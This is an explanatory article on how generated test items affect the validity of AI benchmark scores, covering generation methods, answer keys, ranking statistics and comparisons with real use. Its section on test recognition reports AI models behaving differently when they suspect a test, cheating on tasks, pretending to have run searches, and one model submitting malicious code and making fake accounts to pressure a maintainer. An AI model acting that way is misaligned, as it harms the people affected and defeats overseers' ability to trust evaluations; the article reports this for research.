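# Synthetic data in AI benchmarks: how generated test items affect the validity of scores

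## How synthetic test items are made, and what makes a score valid

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems. It consists of test items, each pairing an input with the output that counts as correct, and a metric, which turns a system's outputs into a score. The word comes from land surveying, where a groove in a fixed surface gave surveyors a reference point for measuring height (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, 2025). Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and the European Union's AI Act relies on benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models carry systemic risk. Benchmarks also steer research. A neural network's 2012 win on ImageNet, an image classification test, set off the deep learning boom (Quanta Magazine, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, 2026).

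A test item is real if it came from someone doing the task for her own purposes, such as a bug report that a programmer filed because her software crashed. It is human-written if somebody composed it as a test, like an exam question, and synthetic if a language model or a template produced it. The model or program that produced a synthetic item is the generator. Whatever the origin of the items, a score should be informative about a population of real tasks, such as the refund requests that a shop receives in a year. That population is the target use.

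### Why builders generate items

Generating test items takes little money or labor. *YourBench* (2025), a program that writes tests from a user's documents, produced new versions of seven subject tests from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions, for under $15 in total. In *InfoSynth*, Garg, Zhao and colleagues (2026) needed between 13 and 27 person-hours for each of six sets of roughly a thousand Python problems. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) cites both the time saved and the shortage of expert-written material in some fields as reasons to generate items.

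Synthetic items are also useful when real data is private or rare. A hospital that can't publish its patients' messages can publish invented ones. If a situation comes up once in ten thousand conversations, a benchmark builder would have to collect about a million conversations to find a hundred cases of it, while a generator can write a hundred in minutes.

Contamination can also distort scores. Language models train on enormous amounts of public text, so a model may have seen a published benchmark's questions and answers before the test. Garg and colleagues cite GSM1k, a new set of arithmetic problems about as hard as those in the older GSM8K, on which models' accuracy fell by up to 8%. Real test items are just as exposed. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark built on real bug reports, in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*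 (Ganhotra, 2026) treats the retirement as the most visible example of a wider problem with contamination and wrong reference answers.

Generated items help only to the extent that they are new. Garg and colleagues start from public problems and say they do not directly address contamination; a model that has memorised a problem presumably has an advantage on a close variant. *YourBench* comes with a collection of documents published after 1 March 2025, chosen so that models would have to read them rather than recall them. That protection ends once newer models have trained on text from that spring.

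### The ways of making an item

*YourBench* generates test items from a document. It splits the document into passages and gives a model one passage at a time, with a summary of the whole document. The model returns a question, an answer and a quotation from the passage that supports the answer. Software then discards items whose quotations do not closely match the passage, and merges near-duplicates. An encyclopedia page on anatomy might yield a question about which nerve controls the diaphragm. Twenty annotators checked 2,000 questions generated this way and judged about 85% of them clear, sensible and answerable from the source. The percentage varied by generator and was 96% for OpenAI's o3 mini.

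Garg and colleagues give a model an existing problem, called a seed, and ask for an easier, equally hard or harder variant. One seed is to write a Python function that adds up an array of numbers. In the harder variant, the array may contain lists nested to any depth. The model can also combine two seeds into one problem.

Test items can be made **from a template**, such as "A train covers *d* kilometres in *t* hours; what is its average speed?" A program draws values for *d* and *t* and divides *d* by *t* to get the answer, so no language model is needed.

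A synthetic item can be made by editing a real one. A model might change the name and product in a customer's email, or add a second complaint. Edits vary in how much of the real item they keep, and some cases are borderline. SWT-Bench takes real bug reports from GitHub, a code-sharing site, but asks the system for a test that exposes the bug, though the person who reported it presumably wanted a repair. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, and its coding sheet on Hugging Face, a dataset-sharing site, lists SWT-Bench under both real tasks and adaptations of another benchmark.

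Some benchmarks use a **simulated user**, a language model that plays the human side of a conversation while the test runs. In one task from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which tests customer-service agents, the model is instructed to play Mei Davis, who is in debt, sad and very brief. She wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The model improvises her messages, so the wording changes from run to run. *T1-Bench* (2026) uses a similar arrangement for tasks such as searching, booking and cancelling.

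### A synthetic item need not have a synthetic answer key

The answer key is the set of reference answers or labels that the metric uses to score a system. It may come from a different source than the test items.

In τ-bench, the conversation is synthetic but people made the answer key. The key for Mei Davis's task specifies that the only change to the shop's database at the end should be the return of the bottle, and that the agent must mention two sums of money. Yao and colleagues rewrote each instruction until they were confident that only one outcome was possible, and ran each retail task more than 40 times to look for ambiguities. A builder could also do the reverse, collecting genuine customer questions and having a model write the reference answers.

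In *YourBench* and *InfoSynth*, both the questions and the answers are synthetic. For *InfoSynth*, Garg and colleagues have the model write a problem, a solution and tests for checking solutions, then run the code and drop any problem whose solution fails. This shows that the solution and tests agree with each other, but not that either fits the question, so the team also read 100 problems from each set by hand and found 96% to 98% of them fully correct. According to *SHELF* (2026), a benchmark for library cataloguing, the trade-off in *YourBench* is that the material is easy to refresh but the meaning of its labels depends on the generator.

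Wrong answer keys and unrealistic items affect scores differently. Suppose 3% of the keys are wrong and a correct answer never matches a wrong key. A perfect system then scores 97%. An error rate of 3% hardly matters for a system that gets half the questions right, but it is larger than the difference between two systems whose true accuracies are 96% and 98%. An item that could never occur in reality may have a correct key and leave the maximum score unchanged, but the score then describes performance on a task nobody does.

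For this reason it makes sense to check items and keys separately, as *BenchBench* (2026) does. Two raters judged, among other things, whether each of 150 model-written items was ambiguous and whether its key was right. At least one rater found a fatal flaw in 5 of the 146 items that both had fully rated, or 3.4%. The raters agreed on 97.3% of items, which means that both found a fatal flaw in only one of those five. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The low flaw rate is encouraging, but it's a rough estimate.

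### Three claims that a score can support

Bean and colleagues use "construct validity", a term from psychological testing, to mean how well a score supports claims about the thing it is supposed to measure. On this view, validity is a property of a claim rather than a test, so the same items can support one claim but not another. *BenchBrowser* (2026) applies this idea by retrieving the benchmark items relevant to a user's purpose, so that the user can judge what the score is evidence for.

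People draw three sorts of claim from benchmark scores:

- a claim about **level**: this assistant resolves 80% of refund requests;
- a claim about **order**: assistant A resolves more of them than assistant B;
- a **diagnosis**: this assistant goes wrong when customers change their minds halfway through.

Some notation makes the difference between level and order precise. For a given system, let $\mu_{\text{syn}}$ be its expected score on the synthetic items and $\mu_{\text{use}}$ its expected score on the target use. The synthetic gap is

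$$\Delta = \mu_{\text{syn}} - \mu_{\text{use}}.$$

A positive Δ means that the system scores higher on synthetic items than on real items from the target use. A level claim based on synthetic items needs either a Δ close to zero or an estimate of Δ good enough to subtract. Confirming that Δ is small or estimating its size requires measuring how the system performs on those real items.

An order claim can survive a large gap. Each system has its own Δ, and for two systems A and B

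$$\mu_{\text{syn},A} - \mu_{\text{syn},B} = (\mu_{\text{use},A} - \mu_{\text{use},B}) + (\Delta_A - \Delta_B).$$

Whether a synthetic test ranks systems correctly depends on how much Δ varies between them. Say system A resolves 70% of real requests and system B resolves 65%. If Δ is 10 points for both, they score 80% and 75% on the synthetic test, so both scores are too high but the order is right. If Δ is 4 points for A and 12 for B, they score 74% and 77%, and B wrongly comes out ahead even though the average Δ is smaller.

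Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, argues in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* that model rankings replicate surprisingly well from one dataset to another, while accuracies fail to replicate even between similar datasets. Some evidence for this comes from outside language models. Researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that is the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different from it as they could make it. They trained the main ImageNet-era network designs on it from scratch and got the same ranking as on ImageNet. But those designs were trained on the new data, and a language model usually isn't trained on the generated test it is given, so the result applies to synthetic items only by analogy.

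Diagnosing a weakness requires a different kind of evidence. The items must isolate the suspected weakness, but they don't have to match the frequencies of real use, and a builder may want a test full of rare cases. If an assistant succeeds on 90% of plain refund requests but only 55% of the same requests with a change of mind added, the change of mind is a likely cause of the drop, unless the generator also made those conversations twice as long. Bean and colleagues warn of a similar problem with answer formats. Of the benchmarks they reviewed, 21.1% require a structured output such as JSON, and a system can fail at the format even when it could answer the question correctly. Even a sound diagnosis doesn't show how often the weakness will matter in service, which depends on how often real customers change their minds.

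It is easy to choose the wrong comparison when measuring Δ. The *YourBench* versions of MMLU were harder than the originals and ranked eight models in the same order. But MMLU is itself a test, so the drop in scores is a difference between two tests. It equals Δ only if answering MMLU questions is the target use.

Many test sets mix items of different origins. The synthetic share, *s*, is the fraction of items that are synthetic, so a set of 500 items with 200 synthetic ones has *s* = 0.4. The share doesn't depend on who made the answer keys. Even when *s* = 0, some items may be human-written rather than real.

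### Measuring agreement between two rankings

To ask whether two test sets put systems in the same order, researchers usually compute Kendall's τ (no relation to τ-bench, whose name refers to tools, agents and users). Take every pair of systems and check whether both test sets agree on which is better. With *n* systems, *C* pairs in agreement, *D* pairs reversed and no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

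Five systems form ten pairs. If the systems rank A, B, C, D, E on real items and A, B, D, C, E on synthetic items, nine pairs agree and one is reversed, so τ = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Identical orders give 1, exactly opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give 0 on average.

τ is coarse when few systems are compared. With five systems, each reversed pair lowers τ by 0.2, and a random shuffle reaches 0.8 or better about 4% of the time (5 of the 120 possible orders). With three systems, a random shuffle gives a perfect score one time in six. τ also doesn't reflect the size of score gaps, so swapping two systems a tenth of a point apart lowers it as much as swapping neighbours ten points apart. Some studies, including *YourBench*, report Spearman's ρ, which is calculated from differences in rank. For the swap of C and D above, ρ is 0.9 and τ is 0.8, so the two measures are not interchangeable.

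### How common synthetic items are, and how often builders check them

Bean and colleagues drew 445 benchmarks from six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, up to 2024, and 29 experts coded them. Most benchmarks combined several sources of items. Builders wrote items by hand for 43.3% of the benchmarks, reused an earlier benchmark for 42.6% and generated items with a language model for 31.2%. Bean and colleagues also report that 47.5% of the benchmarks generate synthetic examples to increase their size. This figure is probably higher than 31.2% because it includes items made from templates, which have their own category in the coding sheet. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. All these percentages are approximate, because agreement was only moderate when two reviewers coded the same paper (0.52 after correction for chance).

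Wang (2026) provides a newer and much larger count in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, which mapped 14,767 papers that introduced or updated a benchmark. Model-generated material appeared in 15.6% of those from 2022, 37.6% in 2023, 49.5% in 2024, 52.5% in 2025 and 51.3% in the first eight months of 2026. A language model assigned the labels, and Wang did not measure their accuracy. Modest labelling errors could not explain the steep early rise, but they could obscure the direction of the small changes since 2024. Material from people or the real world remained common, at 79.0% in 2026, but that category combines real-world and human-written items.

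Checking has not kept pace. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. They also recorded whether benchmark authors had compared their results with results from a more realistic setting, the comparison needed to estimate Δ. Their headline figure is 31.2%, but most of that seems to come from benchmarks that the reviewers already considered realistic. The codebook lists 119 of those and only 23 cases in which the authors had made the comparison.

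## How generated items differ from real use, and whether models notice

A customer who wants a refund may type "still nothing??" and leave the shop to work out which order she means. A language model told to write a refund request is more likely to include the product, the purchase date and a polite closing line. An assistant can act on the model's message at once, but with the customer's it first has to look something up or ask a question. If most test items are this complete and most real messages are not, the assistant's score will probably be too high.

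Real requests may be much shorter than generated ones, or much longer, because people paste in whole documents. They contain spelling errors and leave out context that the writer takes for granted. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), an analysis of chat logs, also mentions ambiguous requests and people mixing languages. Topics differ too. A generator asked for a thousand refund requests may write about shoes and blenders but never about a gift card bought abroad. It may also leave out rare cases or, if the builder asks for them, produce far more than real users do. These differences affect a score only if the system's success depends on them. Spelling errors, for instance, don't matter if the system handles misspelt words as well as correct ones.

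### Comparisons with real conversations

In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026), Mehri, Laban and colleagues compared 24 user simulators with the real users in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from people who received free access in exchange for sharing their transcripts. The team took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations and had each simulator pursue the same goals as the real users, so that the real and simulated conversations covered the same topics. A language model then described how each user made requests, what background they gave, how they reacted to answers and what style they wrote in. The team sorted these descriptions into 500 clusters and compared how often real and simulated users appeared in each.

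Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much simulated users differ from real ones, with 0 meaning identical distributions. Two matched sets of real users differed by 0.028 in coding and 0.020 in writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the closest simulator in coding, at 0.246, but differed from real users by 0.466 in writing. The closest in writing, at 0.411, was UserLM-8b, a small model trained to imitate users, but its training data overlapped with the test data. Larger models were not reliably closer to real users. In coding, the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.423 and the 70-billion-parameter one scored 0.469.

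The simulators came fairly close to real users in what they requested and what context they gave. They were further off in style and in "dialogue acts" such as informing, requesting and confirming. Some of the difference may come from the assistant, because users react to the answers they get. The people in WildChat talked to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, while the simulators talked to a newer Qwen model. Comparing the two groups of real users can't reveal this effect, because both used the older models.

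In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), annotators judged 1,983 facts about 77 users that a system had extracted from real and synthetic conversations. They rejected or doubted a much larger share of the facts from real conversations, so a synthetic test would make extracting facts look easier than it is. However, a random sample of WildChat users was not necessarily more diverse than recent synthetic datasets. Many real users talk only about coding, or try the assistant briefly and leave. WildChat is large enough for researchers to select a more diverse subset, but that subset would no longer reflect how often each kind of use occurs.

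WildChat is an imperfect reference in other ways. Its prompts are about ten times as long on average as those in *Search Arena* (2025), a collection of real conversations with search-enabled models, because people ask different things of a search tool. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) describes how real prompts change over time and differ between user groups and regions. Some of the log is automated traffic rather than conversation. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found large families of near-identical automated prompts in WildChat and kept at most five from any group sharing the same first 100 characters. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in the later data and used only conversations from before September 2024. A benchmark builder who compares synthetic items with a log therefore first has to check whether the log represents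 her target use.

### Measuring mismatch with a classifier

A more general way to measure mismatch is to train a classifier to tell real items from synthetic ones, then test it on items it has not seen. Its balanced accuracy is the average of its accuracies on real and synthetic items, so random guessing gives 50%.

The best possible balanced accuracy is tied to a quantity called total variation distance, or TV. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of item $x$ in the target use and $Q(x)$ its probability in the synthetic set. Then

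$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |Q(x)-P(x)| = \max_A\,[Q(A)-P(A)],$$

where $A$ can be any set of items. TV is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no items in common.

TV limits the synthetic gap. If $f(x)$ is a system's expected score on item $x$, between 0 and 1, then

$$\Delta = \sum_x f(x)\,[Q(x)-P(x)].$$

This sum is largest when the system scores 1 on every item that is more common in the synthetic set and 0 on all the others, so the maximum value of Δ is TV. The opposite scores give the minimum, −TV.

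Now take a classifier that labels every item in $A$ synthetic and everything else real. It is right on a fraction $Q(A)$ of the synthetic items and $1-P(A)$ of the real ones, so

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1+Q(A)-P(A)}{2} \le \frac{1+\mathrm{TV}}{2}.$$

The best classifier reaches this limit. If its accuracy is 60%, TV is 0.2 and Δ is at most 20 points.

Suppose items differ only in length, and half the real items but 70% of the synthetic ones are short. The best classifier labels short items synthetic and long items real. It gets 70% of the synthetic items and 50% of the real ones right, or 60% on average. A system that solves every short item and no long ones scores 70% on the synthetic set and 50% in real use, a gap of 20 points, which is the largest possible here. A system that solves 80% of short items and 60% of long ones scores 74% on the synthetic set and 70% in real use,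 a gap of only 4 points.

The cap holds only if an "item" includes everything that affects the score. If the classifier sees only the questions, and the synthetic answer keys contain more mistakes than the real ones, Δ can exceed the cap.

A larger problem in practice is that nobody knows whether a given classifier is the best possible one. A classifier with balanced accuracy $a$ shows only that TV is at least $2a-1$. At 60%, TV could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1, and a lower bound on TV puts no cap on Δ. Even the lower bound is uncertain with few items, since an accuracy of 60% on 200 unseen items has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. If a classifier can't separate the sets at all, that doesn't prove they are alike, because it may have had too little training data or used the wrong features.

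Mehri and colleagues found that every simulator looked close to real users when they compared the raw text of conversations rather than descriptions of behaviour. They attribute this to shared words and topics, which hid the differences in behaviour. To check that their clusters were meaningful, they showed 15 people three behaviour descriptions at a time, two from one cluster and one from another. People picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance.

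A classifier can also tell synthetic items from real ones by features that don't affect scores. If every synthetic question ends with a question mark and no real one does, the total variation distance between the two sets is 1, but a system that ignores punctuation may score the same on both. Evaluators can check for this by identifying the features the classifier relied on, changing them in the items, and seeing whether scores change.

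### Grading real and synthetic student answers

Researchers can measure Δ directly if they have both real and generated items. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *RealMath-Eval* for model judges, language models that grade answers. They collected 224 handwritten answers from high-school exams, 16 for each of 14 problems on topics such as trigonometry and derivatives. For each answer, they had a language model playing a student write a synthetic counterpart, using weak and strong models to imitate pupils of different ability. Experts marked both sets the same way, and four model judges then tried to reproduce the marks.

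| Judge | Exact mark, synthetic answers | Exact mark, student answers | Δ (points) | Off by 2 or more marks, synthetic | Off by 2 or more marks, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.6% | 37.7% | 29.9 | 12.8% | 28.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 57.8% | 37.9% | 19.9 | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.6% | 33.9% | 17.7 | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.4% | 25.9% | 11.5 | 43.4% | 48.7% |

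All four judges did worse on the students' work, and the judge that was best on synthetic answers had the largest gap. Because the gap Δ can't exceed TV, a gap of 29.9 points implies a TV of about 0.3 or more, so some classifier could tell the two kinds of answer apart at least 65% of the time. Vague marking rules do not explain the judges' errors, since when a second person re-marked 50 of the student answers, the marks matched exactly on 82% and never differed by two or more.

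Gemini was off by at least two marks on 64 student answers. The most common reason, in 26 cases, was that it misjudged how serious an error was, often giving partial credit that the marking rules did not allow. In another 20 cases, it was too lenient about gaps in the logic.

Mao and colleagues tested several explanations. Better instructions did not help. With three alternative prompts, Gemini's exact matches stayed between 35.3% and 38.8%, and its serious errors became more frequent. Adding two marked examples from the same problem left both Gemini and Qwen below 40%. The team also rewrote 72 badly misgraded answers in a standard format while keeping the reasoning, but the judge's marks for 88.9% of them were still off by two or more. Even this small improvement may overstate the effect of style, because the team had picked answers the judge had already misgraded, and a second attempt would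 probably have fixed a few without any rewriting.

They think student mistakes are more varied and less predictable than models' mistakes. They converted the faulty passages into vectors, so that similar passages lie close together, and the average distance between neighbours was 0.176 for students and 0.114 for models. They also used a small language model to measure how predictable each next step was, on a scale from 0 to 1. Faulty student reasoning averaged 0.11 and faulty model reasoning averaged 0.33.

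These measurements fit the explanation but don't establish it. A stronger test would check, using student answers alone, whether judges misgrade the least predictable ones most often. Transcription errors may also contribute, since the judges read a machine transcription of the handwriting, although the team checked it against the scans and removed doubtful cases. The gap was measured on only 14 problems, so its size could be quite different in another exam. The result is still good evidence that a judge's accuracy on model-written answers can be a poor guide to its accuracy on students' work.

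### When the tested model recognises a test

A model may be able to tell test items from real ones. This hardly matters for an arithmetic problem, because the right answer is the same either way. But a safety test often measures what the model chooses to do. Suppose an agent finds a password that would let it finish a task by breaking a rule. If it thinks the scenario is fictional, it may use the password, reasoning that nobody can be harmed. If it instead infers that someone is checking whether it follows rules, it may leave the password alone. Recognizing a test can therefore make a model behave worse or better than it would in real use.

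Recognition of tests has become more common. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported a rate of 1–2% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and a much higher rate for experimental models. Recognition can develop without training on alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as intended. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, tracked OpenAI's o3 through a stage of capabilities training that included no alignment tasks. The share of alignment tests that o3 identified as tests in its written reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6%.

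Interpreting a recognition rate also requires knowing how often the model mistakes real use for a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to label transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each of six groups of existing tests. By the formula above, TV between each group and real traffic is at least 0.93, so TV puts almost no limit on Δ.

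Some of those tests use items written by people, such as the AIME mathematics competition and SWE-bench, which draws on real bug reports. GPT-5.2 seems to have relied mainly on format to recognize tests, such as exam-style wording or an instruction to save code in a file called solution.py. A benchmark builder can therefore start with real items and still make them look like a test.

GPT-5.2 was much less likely to mention testing unprompted. Its reasoning mentioned an alignment evaluation in 26.8% of transcripts from one group of alignment tests, 1.2% of those from another and 0.018% of real conversations. Models may sometimes recognize a test without mentioning it in their written reasoning. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* (2026) found that most of the open-weight models it surveyed almost never mentioned testing, and looked for signs of awareness in their internal activity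 instead. Awareness depended on whether the task was plausible rather than on how realistic the scenario was. If that holds more widely, adding names and dates to an odd request will do little to keep models from recognizing it as a test.

### Whether recognition changes conduct

A high recognition rate doesn't by itself show that scores are wrong. Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 gives more direct evidence, because Anthropic looked for cases in which internal signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of audit transcripts met this standard, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about the direction or size of the change in behaviour, which readers would need to know to correct the score.

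Experiments that change what a model believes are more informative. Hobbhahn reports that removing awareness of the test increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it, so ordinary tests would make those models look too safe. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempted agents to cheat, saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the charted results cover a single environment.

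Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction. They studied long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models succeeded less often in tests than in comparable situations in real use, so Δ was negative. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct objective raised success substantially, and telling it an incorrect objective lowered success. The models that most often stated a wrong objective in their reasoning had the largest gaps.

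The two experiments may be compatible, since peralice's extra line also hinted at what the benchmark measured. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* (2026) supports the idea that a test's supposed purpose matters. When Qwen3-32B treated a request in its reasoning as a test of its ability to follow instructions, it complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it treated the request as a test of its limits. This is a correlation, and the requests that look like safety tests may also be more harmful. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also found no simple relation between awareness and conduct. As training went on in one of their scenarios, o3 reasoned more about how it would be graded, but its rate of bad conduct ended close to where it started.

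Models can also mistake real people for part of a test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, though no harm resulted. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated, but it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Its stated belief about the test therefore did not reliably explain its actions. The researchers recommend treating bad conduct as important evidence even when the model reasons that the scenario is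 a simulation.

Hiding the signs of a test solves only part of the problem, because a test can mislead even when the model believes it is in real use. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* (2026) calls this evaluation–deployment mismatch and gives the example of a convincing test in which a model designs a company's security system. If the company then uses the model for a different security job, the test may have measured the wrong thing.

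### Tests built from deployment records

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* (2026) lists making tests resemble deployment among the possible remedies. Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI, do this by taking a random sample of recent conversations between users and an existing model, cutting each one off after a user's message and having the new model write the next reply. Another model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the team uses the resulting rates as forecasts. After release, they run the same checks on real traffic to measure how accurate the forecasts were. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in all.

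GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12% of these replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.38% for real traffic. The similar rates don't prove that the two sets match, since a better classifier might tell them apart. The stronger reason to expect a match is that real users wrote the prompts.

The forecasts were useful but included some large errors. Among comparable kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases. Predictions based on OpenAI's "challenging prompts" were correct in 7 of 13. Those prompts also come from real conversations, but OpenAI had selected them because earlier models misbehaved on them. Real items can therefore misrepresent real use if the selection is skewed.

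On average, the method forecast rates for GPT-5.4 no better than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. Its largest error was in predicting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Differences between the replay software and the live system seem to have caused most of the largest errors. The team estimates that without these differences, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

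Agents that use tools are harder to replay, because the files and websites they worked with may have changed. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses, which puts synthetic material back into the test. They then showed a GPT-5.4 discriminator pairs of real and simulated sessions from coding work by OpenAI staff. It mistook the simulated session for the real one in 11.6% of pairs at first, and in 49.5%, close to chance, once the imitating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one discriminator.

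Most outside researchers have no access to such records, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 WildChat conversations for each model. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent OpenAI data. They correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time. The WildChat conversations date from 2023 and 2024 and include few of the tools that people use now, so a more recent public log might produce better forecasts.

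Developers can also write tests based on failures they have seen. OpenAI did this after incidents during internal use of a long-running model, and reports that improvement on those tests led to safer behaviour in production. The company also changed the model's training and monitoring in the same period, so it is hard to tell how much the tests contributed.

Replays, like other real data, contain few examples of rare events, and they can't cover uses that don't exist yet. To test before release for a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, a developer has to oversample the conversations where it is most likely, write the scenario, or generate it.

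## Why generated questions are often easier, and when they are not

A language model that writes a test question usually writes the reference answer too. If the question is too hard for the model, that answer is often wrong, and a careful builder discards the item. The remaining questions tend to be ones the generator can solve, and other models can often solve them too. But mistakes in the answer key usually lower scores, and some builders now make questions hard on purpose. The synthetic gap can therefore be positive or negative.

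### Two reading tests regenerated by a model

In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo write new versions of two human-written reading tests based on Wikipedia passages. CondaQA tests whether a model understands negation. For example, given a passage stating that adult manatees lack premolars, the model must decide whether a skull with premolars could belong to an adult manatee. DROP requires counting or arithmetic, such as calculating how many yards longer a game's last touchdown was than its first. Both tests also include slightly edited passages or questions to detect models that answer the original correctly by a shortcut.

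The team first gave GPT-4-Turbo the instructions that the CondaQA and DROP builders had given to human workers. The model followed them poorly, and in a sample of 16 CondaQA questions, only 25% were valid, meaning that they met the original guidelines. The team then wrote new prompts that told the model to find what the passage negates, work out what follows from the negation, and write a question about it. Breaking the job into these steps raised validity to 37.5%.

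Filtering helped more. GPT-4-Turbo wrote eight questions for each passage, further model calls checked them, and the team kept the first question that passed every check. For CondaQA, checking that a question was about the negation, asked about an implication, and had a suitable type of answer brought validity to 68.7%. Also checking for questions that merely restated the negation brought it to 81.2%. With similar filters and a prompt containing examples of nine kinds of reasoning, validity for DROP rose from 25% to 100%. But adding examples of reasoning types to the CondaQA prompt cut validity to 37.5%.

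These percentages come from samples of 16. In larger samples, 72.8% of 114 CondaQA questions and 88.7% of 115 DROP questions were valid.

Sixteen language-processing researchers then compared pairs of generated and human-written items, shown in random order, and chose the item in each pair that better fitted the guidelines. They preferred the generated CondaQA question in 35.5% of pairs and the human-written one in 32.3%. For DROP, the figures were 25.0% and 18.8%. Most of the other pairs were ties. With only about 30 pairs per test, these differences are one or two questions. For DROP edits that add a reasoning step, the researchers preferred the human-written version in 34.4% of pairs and the generated one in 18.8%. Overall, the generated questions looked about as good as the human-written ones.

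The generated questions were easier for models, though. The team kept only valid questions for which at least two of three paid annotators agreed on the answer, and gave both versions of each test to five models. The DROP scores are F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words.

| Model | CondaQA accuracy, human-written | CondaQA accuracy, generated | DROP F1, human-written | DROP F1, generated |
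|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

On average, models scored about 7 points higher on the generated questions for CondaQA and 21 points higher for DROP. The main exception was Llama, which gained almost nothing on CondaQA questions. On a stricter measure, which requires correct answers for all four versions of a passage, it scored 51.2% on the human-written set and only 36.4% on the generated one. But when the team reran the test with a separate chat for each passage, Llama scored 27.9% on the human-written set and 27.3% on the generated one, so the exception may have more to do with how the test was run than with the questions.

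The models rank in the same order on both versions of DROP. On CondaQA, GPT-4o moves from last to first, and Kendall's τ between the two orders is −0.2. Gill and colleagues conclude that synthetic tests can't reliably replace human-written ones even for comparing models. This conclusion seems less certain after the rerun, in which Qwen, not GPT-4o, moved from last to first. All five models scored between 79.7% and 83.1% on the rerun's generated questions, a difference of two questions out of 59, so their order could easily be chance.

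### How much of the difference comes from the generator

Most of the DROP difference may come from an unusually hard set of human-written questions. The team could use only questions for which human-written edits already existed. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on that small sample but 83.1 on 1,000 questions from the original DROP test, close to its 84.8 on the generated ones. On a larger set of original questions, o3-mini scored 84.3 and Llama 70.9. This reduces the difference between generated and human-written questions from 16.6 to 6.6 points for o3-mini and from 24.1 to 3.7 for Llama. These larger sets cover other passages, so this isn't a clean comparison either.

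DROP's builders also required questions that an older reading model, BiDAF, could not answer. Gill and colleagues deliberately omitted that requirement because critics have questioned how natural such questions are. Some of the remaining difference may therefore come from this omission rather than from having a model write the questions.

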